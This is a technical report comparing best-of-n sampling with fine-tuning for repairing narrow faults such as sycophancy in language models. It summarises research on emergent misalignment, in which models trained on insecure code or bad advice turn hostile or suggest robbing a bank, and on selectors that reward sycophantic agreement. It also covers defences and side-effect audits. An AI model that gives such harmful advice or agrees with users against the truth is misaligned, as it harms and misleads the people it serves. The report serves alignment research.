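Fine-tuned models tend to give the same reply repeatedly. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) measured this in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* by asking models to choose between options with stated probabilities, such as A 70% of the time and B 30%. They made 200 separate calls and computed the total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability) between the answers and the target. In this example, answering A every time gives a distance of 0.3.

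In three model families, the version trained to follow instructions did worse than the pretrained version. The average distance over five such targets rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen. OLMo-2, whose developers have released every stage of its training, got worse at each step, going from 0.24 after pretraining to 0.32 after SFT, 0.41 after preference optimisation and 0.44 after RL. Extra training in itself does not seem to be the cause, because a Qwen model pretrained on trillions more tokens, mostly code, scored 0.17.

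Jang and colleagues then added only a fraction of the instruction-tuning update to the pretrained weights. For Qwen, the distance was 0.20 with none of the update, 0.46 with all of it and 0.52 with 1.25 times the update. A small repair should therefore reduce variety less than full instruction tuning does, but we can only guess how much less. Picking a letter at random is also an unusual task for a chat model, and it is very different from writing several different replies to a user who is wrong about the Great Wall.

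Lower variety matters for anyone who plans to add best-of-n sampling after fine-tuning, because several copies of one reply give the selector nothing to choose from. Take two models that each fail 20% of the time with one sample. The first has a coverage of 0.8 on every prompt. The second has made up its mind: its coverage is 0.99 on 80% of prompts and 0.04 on the rest. With a perfect selector, they fail at these rates:

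| Samples | Varied model | Repetitive model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 4 | 0.2% | 17.0% |
| 16 | 0.0% | 10.4% |

A developer who wants to combine the two remedies should therefore measure coverage again after training, prompt by prompt.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it behave badly in general, a side effect called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and the model began to express hostile views on unrelated subjects. In OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), GPT-4o was trained on wrong advice about car maintenance and then answered a request for ways to make money quickly with suggestions that included robbing a bank.

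These experiments train a fault into a model, whereas a repair is meant to remove one, so they apply to repairs mostly by analogy. The closest evidence is reassuring. OpenAI found that training on correct answers in the same narrow fields did not cause emergent misalignment. In the experiments by Kaczér and colleagues, training on good answers left the share of misaligned replies to general questions between 0% and 1.3%, while bad answers in the same fields raised it to between 4% and 26%. Mushtaq and colleagues also describe the spread of lost refusals as emergent misalignment, but their model's compliance with more harmful requests is a milder change than proposing a bank robbery unprompted.

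The analogy is closer if the repair's training signal is wrong. OpenAI also produced emergent misalignment with RL, by rewarding a reasoning model for incorrect information. A selector that scores confident agreement above the truth rewards incorrect information on some prompts too. A deliberate experiment rewards wrong answers consistently, though, and it is an open question how large a share of bad rewards an otherwise sound repair can contain before it causes emergent misalignment.

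Training a model on wrong answers about car maintenance alone can make it misaligned in general. OpenAI found a direction in GPT-4o's internal activations that became more active after training on wrong answers. In ordinary text, the same direction is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Pushing the model along this direction produced misaligned replies, and pushing it the other way reduced them. The training seems to have strengthened a character that the model had already learned from its pretraining text.

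Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, tested whether general misalignment is easier to learn than narrow misalignment. They could make a model learn the narrow kind by adding a KL penalty, but the general kind reached a lower loss and held up better when the model was disturbed. As Kaczér and colleagues summarise the work, it also needs a smaller change to the weights. "Give bad advice" can be pictured as a single adjustment, and "give bad advice about medicine and good advice about everything else" as the same adjustment plus a condition. Soligo and colleagues did not study repairs, but the same bias towards simple solutions could explain why a sycophancy repair without look-alike prompts might teach a model to contradict everyone.

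The effect is also less universal than the early reports suggested. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models, from 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, on insecure code. They compared each with a second version trained on secure code, to exclude any harm that fine-tuning does regardless of content. Only two models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were significantly more misaligned than their secure-code versions in both of two training runs. Three more showed the effect in one run, and the other seven showed it in neither.

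The 2 of 12 result applies to insecure code. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead, all 12 models became more misaligned on their test. Some of this increase reflects the trained behaviour itself, because the test questions are about harm and human safety, as is reckless medical advice. But Kaczér and colleagues used general questions and also found a large gap between fields. In a 7-billion-parameter model, 4% of replies were misaligned after training on insecure code and 20% after training on bad medical advice. Treating 2 of 12 as the general frequency of emergent misalignment would therefore underestimate it.

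Good behaviour can also spread beyond the fine-tuning task. OpenAI trained the model that had become misaligned from training on insecure code on 120 examples of secure code, and its rate of misaligned replies fell to zero.

### Defences and what they cost

Kaczér and colleagues compared several ways of limiting the spread during training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on bad answers about programming, law, medicine or security. Averaging their results over the four fields gives the following:

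| Defence | Misaligned replies to general questions | Bad replies in the trained field | Incoherent replies to general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% | 18.1% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% | 1.3% |
| 5% ordinary data, random | 2.2% | 35.5% | 18.5% |
| 5% ordinary prompts, model's own replies | 1.9% | 36.6% | 14.5% |
| 5% ordinary data, selected | 1.0% | 36.3% | 13.4% |
| Steering during training | 0.8% | 22.8% | 4.1% |

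The model is being trained to give bad replies in the trained field, so a defence that makes those replies less common is interfering with the training. In a repair, the equivalent would be a fault that training fails to fix.

**KL penalty.** This defence penalises the model for departing from the original model's predictions on the training data. It nearly eliminated both misaligned and incoherent replies, but the model learned only about half as much of the intended behaviour. The exact optimum of the RL objective explains why it learned less. If clean replies score 1 and faulty ones 0, the penalty lets training multiply the odds of a clean reply by at most e^(1/β). With β = 0.5 that factor is 7.4, which would raise coverage from 0.8 to 0.97 on the running example's easy prompts and from 0.2 to 0.65 on its hard ones. On a prompt with a coverage of 0.001, it would reach only 0.007, because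 the original model almost always gives a faulty reply there and the penalty keeps the trained model close to it.

Kaczér and colleagues found an extreme version of this with algebra problems in which the operators had swapped meanings. Plain SFT reached 30% to 38% accuracy, while the model trained with the KL penalty stayed at 0% to 1%, where it had started. But on questions in Faroese, where the original model also scored zero, the penalty did no harm and perhaps helped slightly. The results may differ because training had to override a strong existing tendency in algebra but not in Faroese. Developers can apply the penalty only to unrelated prompts, where they don't want the model's behavior to change.

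**Mixing in ordinary data.** Adding 5% ordinary instructions and answers removed most of the misalignment without weakening what the model learned in the trained field. Larger amounts of random data made general replies less coherent. Having the original model write the answers or selecting the data carefully avoided this. The selection method uses models that researchers have deliberately misaligned, and picks answers to which those models assign much lower probability than the original model does. It then discards refusals, which would otherwise dominate the selection. This method works well, but the developer must know in advance what kind of spread to prevent. Zhao and colleagues found that mixing in data protected less when the added examples came from subjects far from the training data.

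**Steering** adds an "evil" direction to the model's activations during training, which puts less pressure on the weights to move in that direction. It gave the lowest misalignment in the table, but it is risky with RL. Without steering, a small model improved from 66% to 91% on school mathematics. With steering, it stayed at 66% or, at a higher strength, fell to 38%.

**Regularising the template tokens.** Zhao and colleagues add a penalty for changing the keys and values of the template tokens, which leaves the model free to change how it processes the question. For Llama-3.1-8B trained on bad legal advice, this raised the alignment score on general questions from 47.5 to 85.6, compared with 64.1 for mixing in data and 68.8 for a KL penalty on other prompts. The model learned somewhat less of the legal behaviour than with plain SFT. When the penalty was applied to the question's tokens instead,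 the model almost stopped learning. Developers have to find out which template tokens carry the behaviour, since the answer differs between models. This method has had less independent testing than the others. Its over-refusal results are the best available for something like a repair, but the model still refused 47% of off-topic questions.

The easiest defence against emergent misalignment is to stop training early. Schreiber and Goldstein saved intermediate versions of each model and looked for the last one that was not significantly more misaligned than its secure-code counterpart. In the seven runs that showed emergent misalignment after training on insecure code, this version had learned 93% of the task on average. If a company's interface doesn't give access to intermediate versions, a lower learning rate may work instead. Training GPT-4o at 3% of the default rate removed about three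 quarters of the misalignment and kept 98% of the task performance.

Early stopping works only if the model learns the task before misalignment spreads. In models trained on medical advice, misalignment appeared when they had learned only 39% of the task on average, and no stopping point kept 90% of the task without it. The figures for insecure code are probably a little optimistic, because the researchers used the same test to choose the stopping point and to judge it, and a real difference may not be statistically significant. Watching a single test can also miss a decline, since alignment and truthfulness both declined in only five of the 15 runs where at least one did.

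**Training on the model's own samples** reduces forgetting, for the reasons given above, and doesn't require tuning a penalty. It works only if the model sometimes writes a good reply.

### Searching for unexpected side effects

Even with all these defences, a developer still needs to know what has changed, and a fixed set of tests finds only the changes someone expected. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, built a pipeline to look for unexpected changes.

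1. It sorts a large collection of prompts into groups with similar content, and both the original and the changed model reply to each prompt.
2. For each group, a language model reads about 20 pairs of replies and proposes a description of how the two models differ.
3. Another language model gets this description and a new reply, without being told who wrote it, and scores how well the reply fits each model.
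4. A statistical test checks whether the scores separate the two models, with a correction that keeps the expected share of false discoveries to 5%.
5. A language model summarises the descriptions that pass.

The third step guards against language models' tendency to describe a difference between two sets of text even when there is none. To test the whole pipeline, Pope and colleagues gave one copy of a model a hidden instruction to adopt a persona, using 36 personas with four runs each. In every run, at least one description identified the persona, even on prompts about other subjects.

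They then examined a version of Llama-3-8B after ten factual edits. The editing method, ROME, computes a weight change for each fact instead of training on examples, and it should affect only those facts. A standard yes-or-no personality test showed almost no change, but the pipeline found many differences. On prompts about personality and values, 41 of 135 descriptions passed, as did 37 of 50 on prompts about people and professions. The edited model often drifted into the politics of Belarus, Albania or the Soviet Union (one edit concerned Tirana, Albania's capital), and described entertainers as political figures. The model was also more willing to justify harm or deception, which no one would have reason to check for based on the edited facts.

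Unlearning appeared to have far fewer side effects. The researchers compared Llama 2 7B with a version fine-tuned to forget Harry Potter. None of the 135 descriptions passed on prompts about personality and values, and on average fewer than one of 15 passed on prompts about common misconceptions. On prompts about people and professions, however, about 10 of 50 passed. The fine-tuned model more often left blanks, gave vague answers or assigned people the wrong roles. The effect was weak, since the scorer would have correctly ranked a pair of replies, one from each model, about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

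Each description costs about $0.09, or about $18 for the 200 in each of these audits. The results depend heavily on the prompts. In the unlearning case, an audit that used only the personality prompts would have found nothing wrong. For a sycophancy repair, a developer would want to include prompts from users who are right, users who ask for an opinion and users who are upset, as well as ordinary requests. Because the pipeline compares typical replies, it can easily miss a new fault that appears once in a thousand samples.

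## Training a model to imitate best-of-n

A developer can combine the two remedies by training a model to write, in one attempt, the kind of reply that best-of-n would have picked. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes this approach for a live voice system, which cannot compare finished candidates because it has to start speaking before its reply is complete. The researchers found the turns that had scored worst in real conversations, sampled new candidates for them, and ran DPO on the best and worst candidates.

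Imitation is possible in principle because best-of-n and RL do nearly the same thing to the original model's distribution.

### The optimum of KL-penalised RL

KL-penalised RL maximises the average of r(x, y) minus β · KL(π ‖ π₀). For a given prompt, let Z be the average of exp(r(x, y)/β) over replies from the original model, and define

π\*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z.

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

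r(x, y) = β log [π\*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β log Z.

If we substitute this for r in the objective, the terms in log π₀ cancel and leave

β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π\*).

Only the KL divergence depends on π, and it is zero when π equals π\* and positive otherwise, so π\* is the optimum. Jiao, Chen and Li (2025) give a similar derivation in *Connections between reinforcement learning with feedback, test-time scaling, and diffusion guidance*. The RL objective is therefore maximized by multiplying each reply's original probability by a factor proportional to exp(r/β). Training only approximates this, because calculating Z exactly would require scoring every possible reply.

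### Best-of-n as a reweighting

Best-of-n also multiplies the original probabilities, but by a factor that depends on rank. Let u be the share of the original model's replies to the prompt that score no higher than y. If no two replies have the same score and no single reply is very probable, then

π⁽ⁿ⁾(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · n·u^(n−1).

With n = 16, the top reply becomes 16 times as probable and the median reply about 1/2,000 as probable. Every reply outside the top 17% loses probability.

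Because u^(n−1) equals exp((n − 1) log u), this is the formula for π\* with log u as the reward and β = 1/(n − 1). *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) proves this equivalence, with a small correction to the reward for replies that are likely to be sampled more than once. Choosing n therefore sets the strength of a KL penalty.

The reward log u rises most steeply at the bottom of the ranking. It increases by 3.9 from the 1st percentile to the median but by only 0.7 from the median to the top, so training on it mainly teaches the model to avoid bad replies. The reward also depends only on the order of the scores. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that these two properties make it harder to exploit than an ordinary reward. But they would not help against the persuasive sycophantic replies in the earlier example, because the selector ranks those replies first however the scores are scaled.

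### The best win rate for a given divergence

A reply at rank u beats a fresh draw from the original model with probability u, so a model's win rate is the average of u over its replies. Finding the highest win rate for a given KL divergence is therefore another KL-penalised RL problem, with u as the reward. Its solution multiplies the original probabilities by a factor proportional to exp(cu), where c = 1/β.

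Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, compared this solution with best-of-n and found almost identical win rates. The gap is largest at n = 2, where best-of-n wins 66.7% of comparisons and the optimal distribution with the same divergence wins 67.6%. At n = 16, their formulas give a gap of about 0.01 percentage points.

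The result depends on the same assumptions as the reweighting formula. A reply wins if the selector scores it higher, so a high win rate need not mean fewer faults. On the always-faulty prompts in the running example, best-of-16 can have a win rate of 94% even though every reply it returns is faulty.

Best-of-n also changes the output distribution more than is needed for a given reduction in the fault, because it ranks the clean replies against each other. As in the earlier comparison of selectors, this ranking doesn't remove any more faults.

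### Fine-tuning on the winners

The simplest way to imitate best-of-n is to draw n replies to each training prompt, keep the one with the highest score, and run SFT on the kept replies. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, this reproduces the best-of-n distribution exactly.

Suppose a model has only four possible replies to the user who insists that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon. The table lists them from lowest score to highest.

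| Reply | Original model | Best-of-2 | After one SFT step on the winners | Best-of-2 applied twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| Agrees, with a hedge | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| Corrects the user | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Corrects the user and explains | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.34 |
| Total faulty | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.24 |

Best-of-2 returns plain agreement only if both draws are plain agreement, which has probability 0.4² = 0.16. It returns one of the two faulty replies with probability 0.7² = 0.49, so the hedged agreement accounts for the remaining 0.33. (The formula with n·u^(n−1) doesn't apply to so few replies. It would give probabilities that add up to 1.3.)

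With a learning rate of 1, one SFT step changes the logits by −0.24, +0.03, +0.12 and +0.09. Each change is the reply's share of the winners minus its current probability. The steps get smaller as the model approaches the winners' distribution, and with enough steps its probabilities converge to those in the best-of-2 column.

Nearly half of the winners in this example are faulty, because when both replies are faulty, the better one still wins. Training on the winners makes the hedged agreement slightly more common than before. If the selector can also tell whether a single reply is faulty, the developer can drop the faulty winners. The model would then learn to give the plain correction 63% of the time and the explained one 37% of the time.

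The last column shows the results when the developer trains the model fully on the winners, draws new pairs from the trained model, and repeats. Best-of-2 from a best-of-2 distribution is the same as best-of-4 from the original. Sessa and colleagues use this in an iterative method that can reach a high n without drawing many candidates at once.

With real language models, SFT on the winners works much less well than the theory suggests. Gui and colleagues saw only a marginal improvement over the original model. In *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2025) tried it on film reviews and found that the model moved too far from the original for the increase in score. One reason is that SFT makes no use of the n − 1 losing replies. It also raises the probability of everything in a winning reply, including wording that had nothing to do with its score.

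### BoNBoN: training on the best and worst replies

Gui and colleagues' own method, BoNBoN, draws n replies to each prompt from the original model and trains on both the best, y⁺, and the worst, y⁻. The reweighting formula gives the change that exact imitation would make to each. With n = 8, the log-probability of the best reply would rise by 1.2 on average and that of the worst would fall by 16.9, which puts them about 18 further apart. For any n, the average gap is

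Gₙ = (n − 1) · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1)).

One part of BoNBoN's loss penalises the model for missing this gap:

( log [π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)] − log [π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)] − Gₙ )².

This is the IPO loss with its constant set by n. It is lowest when the gap between the two replies equals the average gap that best-of-n would produce, whereas DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap grows.

The model can also reach the right gap by making both replies less likely. For example, it could lower the best reply's log-probability by 1 and the worst reply's by 19, which would shift probability to replies outside the training set. When Gui and colleagues trained with this loss alone, that probability tended to go to very long replies. BoNBoN therefore adds the SFT loss on the best replies, which keeps them probable.

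BoNBoN was tested on Pythia-2.8b, a small open model, on two tasks: conversation and summarizing Reddit posts. In conversation, the version with n = 8 won about 85% of comparisons with the original model, close to the 88.9% that theory gives for true best-of-8, and the average length of its replies changed little. DPO and IPO changed the average length much more to reach a similar win rate, in some cases nearly doubling it. The estimated KL divergence did not reflect these changes well, so a developer who monitors only KL could miss them.

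For example, when asked to list dirty words, the BoNBoN model declined in one short sentence, while an IPO model with a similar win rate wrote a rambling apology. However, the same reward model selected the training replies and scored the results. The experiment is good evidence that BoNBoN imitates best-of-n, but not independent evidence that the replies were better.

### Variational best-of-n

SFT on the winners minimises KL(π⁽ⁿ⁾ ‖ π), which penalises the model for giving a low probability to any reply that best-of-n would return. Amini and colleagues minimise the divergence in the other direction, KL(π ‖ π⁽ⁿ⁾), which penalises the model for writing replies that best-of-n would rarely return. They call the method variational best-of-n. A simplified version has three steps:

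1. Draw a fixed number of replies to each training prompt from the original model, and score them.
2. Have the model being trained write its own reply, and estimate u as the share of the stored replies that score lower.
3. Update the model by RL, with log u as the reward and a KL penalty of β = 1/(n − 1).

The full version calculates the reply's probability under best-of-n more exactly, but the two versions performed about equally well. Because n appears only in the formula, a higher n does not require more samples. With n = 10, estimating the ranks from 32 stored replies per prompt took 10 minutes on one GPU, and the trained model was competitive with versions that used many more replies.

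Amini and colleagues first tested the methods by training a small model to continue film reviews positively. They trained versions with many settings of each method and looked for the ones that no other fine-tuned model beat on both win rate and KL divergence. Half of these came from variational best-of-n, 42% from DPO, and 4% each from ordinary RL and BoNBoN. When they used the average score instead of the win rate, variational best-of-n again accounted for half and ordinary RL for a third. True best-of-n did better than all the fine-tuned models.

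The second test used Pythia-2.8b, trained to summarise Reddit posts with n = 100. A larger reward model that had played no part in training judged the summaries. True best-of-n again had the highest win rate, followed by variational best-of-n. The variational method clearly beat ordinary RL at low sampling temperatures, where the model mostly picks its most likely words, and roughly matched it at high ones. BoNBoN and DPO were competitive only at low temperatures.

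BoNBoN therefore looks much better in Gui and colleagues' experiments than in Amini and colleagues'. Each team found its own method best, and they used different settings and judges, so it is still uncertain which method is better.

A good score does not rule out a fault, as one of the published summaries illustrates. The woman who wrote the post had been with her boyfriend for three years and lived with him for two. The variational model's summary describes her as "happily cohabiting for three years with boyfriend of two years". We can't tell from one example how often this happens, but a developer might be trying to remove this kind of unsupported statement.

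Sessa and colleagues combine the two directions of KL divergence. In a summarisation experiment with n = 8, an equal mix brought the model close to best-of-n by both measures. It also raised the average rank of the model's replies about as much as the variational direction alone, and more than the SFT direction alone.

### Training a model for use with best-of-n

*An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) notes that after one round of imitation, a model can at best match best-of-n sampling from the original model. Developers who plan to keep using best-of-n can instead use inference-aware fine-tuning, which trains the model so that the selected reply is as good as possible.

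Ordinary RL is poorly suited to training a model for use with best-of-n because it rewards each reply separately. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) summarises earlier work in which RL improved single replies but reduced variety, which best-of-n needs. Inference-aware RL instead maximises the average reward of the reply that best-of-n returns. With a perfect selector and replies that either pass or fail, this average is 1 − (1 − c)ⁿ for a prompt with coverage c.

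The derivative of this expression, n(1 − c)^(n−1), is largest for prompts with low coverage. With n = 16, a small increase in coverage has almost no effect on an easy prompt, because best-of-16 hardly ever fails there. On a hard prompt with a coverage of 0.2, the success rate rises by 0.56 times the increase in coverage, and with a coverage of 0.001, by nearly 16 times. Training therefore concentrates on the prompts where best-of-n still fails.

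*Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2025) approximates the best-of-n distribution with a smooth exponential weighting by rank, because picking a winner is a discrete choice with no useful gradient. The weighting has the same form as Gui and colleagues' optimal distribution. Chow and colleagues then trained Gemma 2B, a small open model, on mathematics and programming.

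| Test | Original model | Inference-aware RL |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, a learned selector picks from 32 answers | 26.8% | 30.8% |
| Mathematics, at least one of 32 answers is correct | 60.0% | 67.0% |
| Programming, at least one of 16 programs is correct | 61.6% | 67.1% |

Ordinary RL lowered the programming score to 59.8%. The gains in the table come from different versions of the method. The version trained with the learned selector scored best when that selector chose the answer. Versions trained with the correct answers improved that score less, although they produced a correct answer more often. The selector itself was also a serious limit, since for the original model it missed the correct answer on more than half of the problems where one of the 32 answers was right.

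Training for a large n could make single replies worse, since the objective gives almost no reward for better replies to prompts where best-of-n already succeeds. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) warns that optimising for at least one success in k attempts can lower the success rate of a single attempt. In Chow and colleagues' main experiment, however, single-sample accuracy rose from 22% to 26%. A developer correcting a narrow failure should still test single replies, because some applications may call the model without the selector.

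### What imitation keeps and what it inherits

The main advantage of imitation is that the system writes only one reply per prompt and can show it word by word. Suppose a developer draws 16 replies to each of 10,000 training prompts, or 160,000 in total. Best-of-16 generates 15 extra replies for every user prompt, so it would generate that many extra replies after about 10,700 prompts. Training also takes compute, but a busy service would soon save that much too.

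The correction can also spread to new kinds of prompt. Amini and colleagues trained their summarisation models only on posts asking for relationship advice, and most of the models did about as well on posts about other subjects. This is encouraging for correcting narrow failures, although the ability to write a good summary may carry over more easily than the ability to recognise when a user is wrong.

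Training a model to imitate best-of-n still requires a good selector. *Majority of the Bests* (2025) observes that on harder questions, models write fewer correct answers and reward models are worse at telling them from wrong ones. The answers selected on hard prompts are therefore the most likely to be wrong, and training on them builds the selector's mistakes into the weights.

Repeated rounds make this problem worse. In the earlier example with persuasive sycophantic replies, best-of-4 fails about 4% of the time. But four rounds of perfect best-of-4 imitation with the same selector are equivalent to best-of-256, which fails 92% of the time. Each round looks like a modest step, so the developer needs to measure the failure rate after every round with a judge that does not share the selector's errors.

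Even with a perfect selector, 11.3% of the best-of-4 winners in the running example are faulty, and almost half of those come from the always-faulty prompts. Training on the faulty winners would teach the model to write the highest-scoring version of the fault. Filtering them out avoids that, but the training set then has no examples from the always-faulty prompts, so any improvement on those prompts has to come from what the model learns from other prompts.

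## When a good reply is rare or hard to learn

Both remedies need training data. Fine-tuning uses it to train the model to write good replies, while best-of-n sampling uses it to train a selector to recognise them. In *Learning to Choose or Choosing to Learn*, Somerstep, Raman and colleagues (2026) show that whether best-of-n needs less data depends on the task, even though recognising a good reply often seems easier than writing one. To prove how much data each method needs, they study a simplified setting in which replies are strings of zeros and ones.

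### Strings of zeros and ones

A prompt x is a string of bits, and every reply has T bits. A rule f replaces the language model, taking the whole string so far and returning the next bit. Applying f T times, appending each new bit to the string, produces the reply. The developer can use any rule in a set F, and a target rule f\* determines the correct replies.

The two methods receive different data:

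- SFT gets m prompts with good replies. It picks the rule in F that makes the fewest mistakes when predicting each bit of these replies from the correct bits before it.
- Best-of-n gets m prompts, each with one reply from the original model and a label of right or wrong. Each rule in F supplies a candidate reward model, which approves the replies that match the rule's own. Training picks the reward model that disagrees with the fewest labels. The system then draws n new replies to each prompt and returns one that the reward model approves, if there is one.

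The whole-string score requires all T bits of a reply to match the target's reply. The last-bit score requires only the final bit to match, as when a mathematics test checks only the final answer. The best-of-n results also assume that the original model's coverage is at least some α > 0 on every prompt.

### When the model can represent the target

The simplest case is that F contains f\* and every example reply is exactly what f\* would write. Ignoring constant factors, the failure rate after SFT is then at most

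V · log T / m

under either score. V is the VC dimension of F, a measure of flexibility: the largest number of inputs for which F has a rule to produce every possible pattern of outputs. For best-of-n under the last-bit score, the bound is

V · T · log m / (a · m), where a = −log(1 − α).

Increasing reply length from 100 bits to 1,000 multiplies the SFT bound by 1.5 and the best-of-n bound by 10. SFT has the advantage because each example shows all T steps, while a label for the last bit shows only their final result.

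Somerstep and colleagues also prove that best-of-n can need data in proportion to T. They construct a task with a coverage of 1/2 on which, given fewer than VT/2 labelled replies, best-of-n has at least a 1 in 16 chance of a failure rate of 1/256 (about 0.4%) or more, however many candidates it draws. Because that failure rate is so low, the proof shows how the data requirement grows but doesn't show that best-of-n would do badly.

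Under the whole-string score, log T replaces T in the best-of-n bound too. The bound can still be large, because coverage is now the probability that the original model gets the entire string right. If the model gets each bit right independently with probability 0.9, it gets a 50-bit reply right only 0.5% of the time, and the best-of-n bound is about 130 times as large as with a coverage of 1/2.

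### A short string worked by hand

SFT can fail completely if no rule in F predicts every bit correctly, even when the examples are perfect. In the paper's proof, the prompt is always 01, the correct reply is all zeros, and only the last bit counts. F contains two rules:

- f₁ writes 1 if the string so far has at least as many ones as zeros, and otherwise 0.
- f₂ writes 1 if the string so far has exactly one 1, and 0 if it has two or more.

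For a reply of four bits, SFT compares their predictions as follows:

| Correct string so far | Correct next bit | f₁ predicts | f₂ predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 01 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 010 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0100 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 01000 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Mistakes | | 1 | 4 |

SFT therefore picks f₁. More data would not change this, because every example is the same.

When each rule generates its own reply, f₁ first outputs 1, which makes the string 011. Ones now outnumber zeros, so it outputs another 1, and the finished reply is 1111. The last bit is wrong, so the reward is zero. f₂ also starts with 1, but 011 contains two ones, so it outputs only zeros after that. Its reply is 1000, and the last bit is right. SFT has selected f₁, even though f₁ always fails and f₂ always succeeds.

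The cause is teacher forcing. SFT gives the rule the correct earlier bits during training, but in use the rule has to continue from its own. f₁ predicts well after a correct start but never recovers from a wrong one. If SFT had compared the example with each rule's own reply, it would have counted four mistakes for f₁ and one for f₂, and picked f₂. Somerstep and colleagues therefore suggest looking for versions of SFT without teacher forcing. RL already trains on what the model itself writes. The same gap between training and use may be why the small Portuguese model learned to predict refusals in DPO without writing any.

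Best-of-n works well on this task. The reward model from f₁ gives high scores to replies that end in 1, and the one from f₂ gives high scores to those that end in 0, so a single labelled reply is enough to identify the correct reward model. If replies should end in 0 and half of the original model's replies do, best-of-4 fails one time in 16, because all four samples must end incorrectly.

In general, best-of-n can fail only if none of the n candidates is good or if the reward model mislabels at least one of them. If the best available reward model mislabels a fraction κ of the original model's replies, then with unlimited training data the failure rate is at most about

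nκ + (1 − α)ⁿ.

At the best n, this bound equals (κ/a) · (1 + log(a/κ)). With a coverage of 0.5 and a reward model that is wrong 1% of the time, the bound is 7.6%, at n = 6. With a coverage of 0.05 it is 51%, and with a coverage of 0.01 it guarantees nothing. In that last case, a useless reward model that rejected every reply would also be wrong only 1% of the time. The rarer good replies are, the more accurate the reward model must be, so the paper's claim that best-of-n still gains when F lacks the target holds only if κ is small enough compared with α.

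### When example replies vary

Even when F contains the target rule, SFT can learn slowly if the examples include bits the target would not have written. In the paper's construction, a reply is good if it ends in 0. The examples all end in 0, but their other bits are coin flips. F contains the rule that always writes 0, along with many rules that copy bits from a particular part of a random prompt. A copying rule ends its reply in 0 only half the time.

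The SFT loss weights every bit equally, although only the last one affects the score. On the coin-flip bits, every rule is wrong half the time. On the last bit, the correct rule makes about m/2 fewer mistakes than a copying rule over m examples. But each rule's total number of mistakes varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about √(mT)/2, where T is the number of bits in a reply. If there are many copying rules, one of them will probably make fewer mistakes in total than the correct rule. With fewer than T · log|F|/2 examples, where |F| is the number of rules, SFT picks a copying rule with a probability of at least 1/4. For replies of 100 bits and 1,000 rules, that threshold is about 345 examples.

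The best-of-n bound for this case does not depend on T. Each labelled reply eliminates about half of the remaining copying rules, so 20 would almost certainly eliminate all 1,000. SFT eventually finds the right rule, but Somerstep and colleagues do not settle how much data it needs, because their upper bound grows with T² and their lower bound with T.

Data for a real repair is partly like this. People who write corrections for a sycophancy dataset will word them in many different ways, but only the verdict on the user's claim matters for fixing the fault. Having the model write the examples should reduce the problem, because the wording is then close to what the model would have predicted anyway.

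### Assumptions that real repairs break

The most important of the theory's assumptions that fail is that coverage is above α on every prompt. It is false for the always-faulty prompts in the running example. The theory also assumes correct labels, which people and reward models do not always give.

The theory assumes that training starts from nothing, picks a rule from F using only the m examples, and breaks ties at random. A repair starts from a model that already does almost everything right and needs a small change. For a network with billions of weights, V is so large that the bounds exceed 1 for any realistic dataset. They are therefore useful for showing how data needs grow with reply length, but not for estimating how much data to collect.

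The negative results come from tasks built to make one method fail, and prove only that such failures are possible. The setting also leaves out side effects and assumes that test prompts come from the same source as training prompts. Somerstep and colleagues conclude that SFT suits cases where the model can represent the target and best-of-n suits cases where it can't, and that SFT should improve relative to best-of-n as models become more flexible. For most narrow failures the model can surely represent good behaviour, since it already behaves well on other prompts, and this favours SFT if the examples are consistent.

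### Grade-school mathematics in 2021

The theory grew out of an older experiment in which best-of-n did better. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 7,500 training and 1,000 test problems in school mathematics, in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They compared two ways of using the training problems to improve GPT-3 models with 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. One was to run SFT on the written solutions for 20 passes through the data and take a single answer to each test problem. The other was to run SFT for only two passes, sample 100 solutions to each training problem, and train a verifier to predict which had reached the correct answer. The verifier then chose among 100 new solutions to each test problem.

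With little training data, the verifier did not help. Cobbe and colleagues think it memorised the correct answers instead of learning to recognise good reasoning. With more data it outperformed SFT alone, and on the full training set the 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier did slightly better than the 175-billion-parameter model without one.

Somerstep and colleagues suggest that even the larger model could not fit the written solutions perfectly, which would put the experiment among the cases that favour best-of-n. A simpler possible explanation is that the verifier's system had more training examples and used more computation. Although the number of problems was the same, the verifier learned from 750,000 labelled solutions and SFT from 7,500 written ones, and the verifier's system used 100 times as many samples per test problem.

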